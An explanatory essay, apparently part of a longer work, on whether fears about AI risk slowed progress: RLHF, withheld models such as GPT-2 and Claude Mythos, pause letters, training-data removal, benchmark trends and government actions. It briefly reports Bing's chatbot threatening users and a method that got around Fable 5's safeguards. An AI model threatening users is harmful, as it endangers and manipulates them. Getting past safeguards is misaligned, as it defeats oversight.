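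The main critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. One reply was that $10 billion was only 2–5% of the critic's own estimate of total AI investment in 2023, so holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by perhaps one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would have a larger effect, because more of it would go to the most ambitious research.

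They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to the training method. OpenAI had two otherwise similar models from 2022, one trained only to imitate good answers and the other also trained against a reward model. The defenders called the second only modestly better, and thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use. The critic's best evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which soon became notorious for threatening users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had rushed it out without this kind of training from human feedback. If so, human feedback may have been what made ChatGPT a viable product rather than an embarrassment.

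Another commenter raised a harder problem for the defence. If companies would have developed the method anyway, safety researchers cannot take much credit for its benefits either. The reply was that developing it sooner and differently still matters, which is true, but applies to the speed-up as well as to the benefits. Anthropic counts human feedback as real safety research because later methods depended on it, including one in which a model judges answers against written principles. Since the laboratories have claimed the benefit, it seems fair to hold them responsible for some of the speed-up too. A few weeks is a reasonable guess, though nobody can check it.

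### Holding back a release

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a model for fear of misuse for the first time. The model, GPT-2, could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions at first, then larger ones in May and August and the largest in November.

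OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 delayed its public release by nine months at most. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of that version, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It did not pause its research, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI never published GPT-3 for others to download. It sold access instead, which let it watch for misuse and also earned money, so from then on it had both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same policy.

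Anthropic gave up more when it first decided to hold back a model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to demonstrate abilities beyond those the public had already seen. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Claude was still private. Anthropic began offering Claude early in 2023, by which time, it said, the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. It had given up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, although nobody knew in the spring of 2022 how large the market would be, and a young company might have been slow to launch a product anyway.

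The most serious case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, announces that the company will not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers found them. The company's written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision is better evidence of worry than compliance with a rule would have been.

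Withholding a model also draws attention to it, so a sceptic could see the decision as marketing. The programmer Simon Willison, who did not have access, thought the security risks were credible and the delay reasonable. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement.

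Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for fear of misuse, but its staff had been using the model since 24 February. Fear of autonomy had delayed that internal use while the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. This was the first time Anthropic had made such a check before wide internal use.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations had access to the Mythos model by early June. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which it described as safe enough for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The system passes Fable 5 users' questions about certain subjects, such as hacking or dangerous biology, to a weaker model,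 including some questions from legitimate scientists.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the November 2026 version to vetted security teams and biologists because others could use it for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. The public gets the same model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so the safeguards reduced performance very little on that test. The safeguards are a lasting limit on use and have required new research on detecting dangerous requests, but they do not limit how capable Anthropic makes the underlying model.

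### Calls to stop the research

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

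The record on the Epoch index then barely rose for nearly a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus narrowly did the following February. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. One could cite this as evidence that the letter had an effect.

Altman's remark would be weak evidence that the letter calling for a pause influenced OpenAI, since he could have said the same thing without the letter. GPT-4 had finished training in the summer of 2022, and its successor needed many more chips, which take time to buy and install. Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI's competitors did not pause and spent the year catching up.

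In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter and stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and more than 100,000 others signed, but again no leading laboratory stopped its work.

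On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors without people, and it raised the idea of slowing AI development. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026) reports the company's claim that the length of task AI can complete alone was doubling about every four months. Some headlines overstated its proposal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. In the passage quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), Anthropic said only that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, and it did not offer to stop first.

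Five days later it released Fable 5, which set a new record on the index.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, a few days before its warning. A warning that AI is about to become immensely powerful may please investors, and a pause would benefit a company in the lead. The Internet Governance Project disputed the danger itself and noted that earlier predictions of mass unemployment had not come true. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts from other critics.

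Anthropic's decision to keep going can be explained without assuming self-interest. A company that believes its rivals will continue expects that stopping alone would only reduce its market share and influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a real slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The biologists of 1974 reached a similar agreement, but AI companies have much more money at stake and trust one another less.

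*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff at these companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown in AI development. Their statement had fewer signatures than the Google employees' 2018 letter against Project Maven. It asked only for the ability to slow down later, and the signatories did not threaten to stop work.

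### Removing a skill during training

The Chinese company Moonshot went further than a limit on release when it changed what its model learned. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026, it took out material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results on one hacking test:

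| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Moonshot's figures are unusually useful because they include an estimate of the counterfactual. The score rose by 48 points with the removal, compared with an estimated 57.5 without it. Fear of misuse therefore reduced the model's improvement by about a sixth, and the released version was still far better at hacking than the one before. General programming skill probably explains much of this, since a model that understands software well can find weaknesses in it without being trained on instructions for attacking it.

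Moonshot had a particular reason to remove the skill during training, because it cannot screen users' questions as Anthropic does. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can download and run them. It also can't stop anyone from training a published model on the missing material. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the release of the earlier Kimi K3, whose hacking ability lagged far behind that of the best American models in an independent British test. The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November.

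### The pace of progress

None of these warnings and limits had an obvious effect on the Epoch index. The table gives the highest score on the index at the time of each event.

| Date | Event | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | 126 |
| October 2025 | Statement against superintelligence | 150 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | 159 |
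| Early June 2026 | Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown | 162 |
| November 2026 | Release of Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The research group Epoch AI calculated that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year. Progress was even faster later in 2026. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by five points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. A rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 would have put the record at about 167 by then.

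The arrival of reasoning models is a good technical explanation for the change of pace in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up at around that time. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed their new training methods at tasks of that kind. Nothing about the timing suggests that changing fears about AI were responsible.

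Steady growth does not prove that warnings had no effect. If the record would have risen by 16 points a year without those fears, the difference after two years would be only 4 points, which is often smaller than Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model (159 to 166 for Fable 5). There is also no good comparison group. Every leading laboratory heard the same warnings, and Chinese laboratories, which may have taken them less seriously, also had fewer advanced chips.

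Fear could also have both sped up and slowed down AI progress. It helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, which have set most of the records since 2023, but it may also have led both to delay some models. If the two effects were about equal, the index would look the same as if fear had no effect.

The index is also a poor measure of restraint. It averages many abilities, so removing one dangerous skill hardly affects it, and Epoch lists no score for Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. The scores do suggest that withholding one model can gain only a little time. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point below Fable 5. This comparison does not measure hacking ability, where Mythos may have been further ahead, and those few weeks may have been enough to repair some important flaws.

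### Governments and courts

Anthropic also sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

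The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had called a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

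Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how its AI could be used, and its research continued. Its refusal to drop its conditions did not keep AI out of the armed forces, because the Pentagon had signed contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors in 2025. The dispute may still influence other companies. Google gave up its pledge against weapons work without any penalty, while Anthropic kept its conditions and lost a customer, so a manager who shares Anthropic's worries now has a strong reason to keep quiet about them.

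In June 2026 the US government acted on its own fears of misuse. Three days after Fable 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

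The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order restricted use of the models, but it also affected research because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who could no longer work with the company's best models. The government later lifted the order, and by November Anthropic had released two further versions of Fable, so any harm to its research was short-lived.

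The White House has since preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This should move some people and money into checking models, but it does not require any company to train weaker ones.

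Only one of these outside pressures targets the research itself. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that their technology could threaten humanity.

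The case is too new to have affected research, but it may affect what executives say. For a decade they could warn about AI while building it, and the warnings helped them recruit staff and raise money. If a court accepts those warnings as evidence against them, their lawyers will probably advise them to stop giving warnings.
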